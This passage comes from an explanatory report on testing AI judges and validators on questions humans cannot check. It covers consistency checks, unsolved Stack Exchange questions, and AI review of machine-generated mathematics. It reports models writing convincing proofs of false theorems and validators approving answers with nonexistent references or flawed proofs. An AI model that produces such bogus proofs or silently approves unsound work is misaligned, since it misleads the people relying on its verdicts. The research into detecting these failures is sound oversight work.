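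Researchers can also plant errors in correct proofs, so they know the flaws in advance. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made 48 flawed or complete solutions to six problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded them from 0 to 7, giving the same grade 58% of the time and grades within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of 20 models agreed with human grades as closely. This approach could produce very difficult tests, because an error can be much easier to plant than to find. But someone must first have a correct proof, and a planted error may not resemble the mistakes a strong model makes.

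### Contradictions

Some mistakes can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second number is lower, at least one of them is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general test. They look for inputs with a relation P that guarantees a relation Q between the true answers. If a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them must be wrong, and a person needs to understand only P and Q to see this.

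They applied the test to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the whole position doesn't change who is winning. Among 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the original and the rotated or reflected version differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When a player had only one legal move, the rating should have been the same before and after that move, but it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of 400,000 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that cut its own estimate of the player's winning chances from 68% to 0%.

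Stronger play reduced the contradictions slowly. Searching eight times as many positions cut them by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on ordinary positions is weak evidence of what an optimizer could find. Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in language models. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse in some later years, and GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a defendant bail when the criminal record was longer.

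A developer could use the same idea to make a judge abstain. A judge that approves both a proof of a claim and a proof of its negation should withdraw both verdicts. Material for such tests is easy to get, because models often argue for false claims. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that the strongest model on the BrokenMath benchmark wrote supposed proofs for about 29% of the false theorems it received.

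Passing these checks proves much less than failing them. An engine that rated every position 0 would never contradict itself in the chess tests. A judge that misunderstands a field in the same way every time can also be consistent, and training for consistency could remove a judge's contradictions without correcting its misunderstanding.

### Unsolved questions

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on open questions. The researchers started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and selected 500 that were at least two years old and had attracted interest. Most were scientific or technical, but some were about history or asked for the title of a half-remembered novel. Language models answered the questions, and other models, called validators, selected the answers that humans should review.

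Because the open questions had no answer key, the researchers first tried the validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Only 65 were right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when simply asked to judge correctness, approved 445 answers, including 59 of the right ones. The best validator combined Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Each model checked the answer in three stages, several times per stage, and both had to approve. This validator approved only 40 answers, of which 16 were right.

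That validator's accuracy was 85.4%, below the 87% it would have scored by rejecting every answer. It was still useful as a filter, because 40% of the answers it approved were right, compared with 13% of all the answers. But making a validator stricter didn't reliably make its approvals more trustworthy. When o3 worked alone, going from three rounds of checks to five cut the share of approved answers that were right from 31% to 26%, and o3 also approved fewer of the right answers.

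On the open questions, 144 answers passed a three-stage check. People managed to evaluate 91 of them and found 10 (11%) correct. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references that the validator had missed.

The fall from 31% to 11% in the share of approved answers that were right could be due to the validator doing worse on unfamiliar questions, or to right answers being rarer there. On the exam, the three-stage check with o3 approved about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones. If it did equally well on the open questions and only 4% of the answers there were right, about 11% of its approvals would be right. To find out whether the validator did worse, people would also have to evaluate a sample of the answers it rejected.

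### Waiting for the truth

Some questions that nobody can answer today will have answers later. A researcher can record a judge's verdicts and confidences now, leave them unchanged, and score them once the answers are known. This is the closest available test of a judge on questions no human can evaluate, because the judge can't have seen the answers in training or copied a settled human opinion. It would also eventually expose the silent failure described earlier, for example if 40% of a judge's accepted verdicts were wrong when the promised error rate was 5%.

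Many such cases now come from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that about half the manuscripts were unverified at release. OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day later because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

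Nie, Ye and colleagues used OSVerify, this time with frontier models, to review 11 OpenAI preprints that each addressed a central problem. In all 11, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision. As with the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a judge could have correctly believed the result while wrongly approving the proof.

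Earlier screening of AI-generated mathematics also passed many inadequate solutions on to experts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened attempts at 700 open conjectures from a collection associated with Paul Erdős, and people then reviewed the candidates. They classified 13 conjectures as addressed, eight of them because someone had already published a solution. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that of 200 candidate solutions marked correct or incorrect in that project, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct".

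These cases show that AI review misses errors, but not whether a confidence threshold would have caught them. To test that, a study needs to record the judge's confidence in every proof, including the ones it rejects, before experts rule on them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) has the first half of such a test. Its models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs for 200 randomly chosen conjectures, in three passes. An LLM reviewer accepted 80% to 85% of the results from the first two passes and all 17 from the third. Experts haven't settled which results are right. Those 17 would be a good place to start checking, because the reviewer accepted all of them even though the third pass presumably dealt with the hardest conjectures.

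A proof checker can verify an answer without an expert reading the whole proof. *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that most open problems ask for a general proof rather than an object that a short program could test. Lean, a proof checker, can check these general proofs too. If a model proves the negation of a conjecture, Lean can also confirm that the conjecture is false.

Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the one the judge ruled on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, but the code for about 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said it did. A researcher who counted all 290 as confirmed would give some judges credit for verdicts that nobody had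 tested.

A judge that rates forecasts can also be scored once the outcomes are known. But good calibration on questions that resolve in a month may not carry over to questions that take 20 years, and the 20-year results will arrive too late to help in choosing a judge today.

Many of the actions an approval judge might face will never provide a clean answer:

- If the judge blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a court that jails a suspect and so never learns whether the suspect would have reoffended.
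- If an approved action does irreversible harm, the truth comes out only after abstaining would have mattered.
- Some harms are too spread out or slow for anyone to trace to one decision, and some disputes are about values, so waiting doesn't settle them.

The cases that get settled are also a biased sample. Mathematicians probably formalize the proofs they find clearest or most important first, and a judge may do better on those than on proofs that remain unsettled.

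### Does difficulty leave a trace?

An optimist can argue that a judge can recognize when a question is beyond its ability without knowing the right answer, because hard cases tend to look different. Kapoor and colleagues' trained models gave lower confidence on questions with no known answer, and Ballon and colleagues' judges disagreed more often as the problems got harder. In the First Proof test, a single verdict from gpt-oss-120b couldn't meet the 5% limit, but using the share of 16 votes against a proof made it possible to reject more than a third of the invalid proofs.

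Pessimists reply that the dangerous errors are the ones every judge makes confidently. Additional votes from a judge stopped helping after a while, because they only measure that judge's opinion more precisely. Judges also tend to share doubts, as Yue and Vance found, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The clearest example is a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers missed a mistake in an earlier version, and so did Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro in 12 rounds of AI review.

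But OSVerify found that mistake, which another way of reading the paper had missed. In the First Proof test, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors, though the second task is narrower and another step must first find the error. Some errors that seem to leave no trace may therefore be found with a better search. The evidence favours abstaining when there is a warning sign, but gives no reason to treat the absence of one as proof of competence.

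How much a warning sign helps depends on how much more often it flags wrong verdicts than right ones, which nobody can measure on the hardest cases. In the invented example, 480 of the 800 accepted verdicts were right and 320 were wrong. Suppose disagreement between judges flags three quarters of the wrong verdicts and a fifth of the right ones. Withdrawing the flagged verdicts leaves 384 right and 80 wrong, so the error rate falls from 40% to 17%. But the developer sees only that the system withdrew 336 verdicts and kept 464, and those counts would be the same whether none or most of the 464 were wrong.
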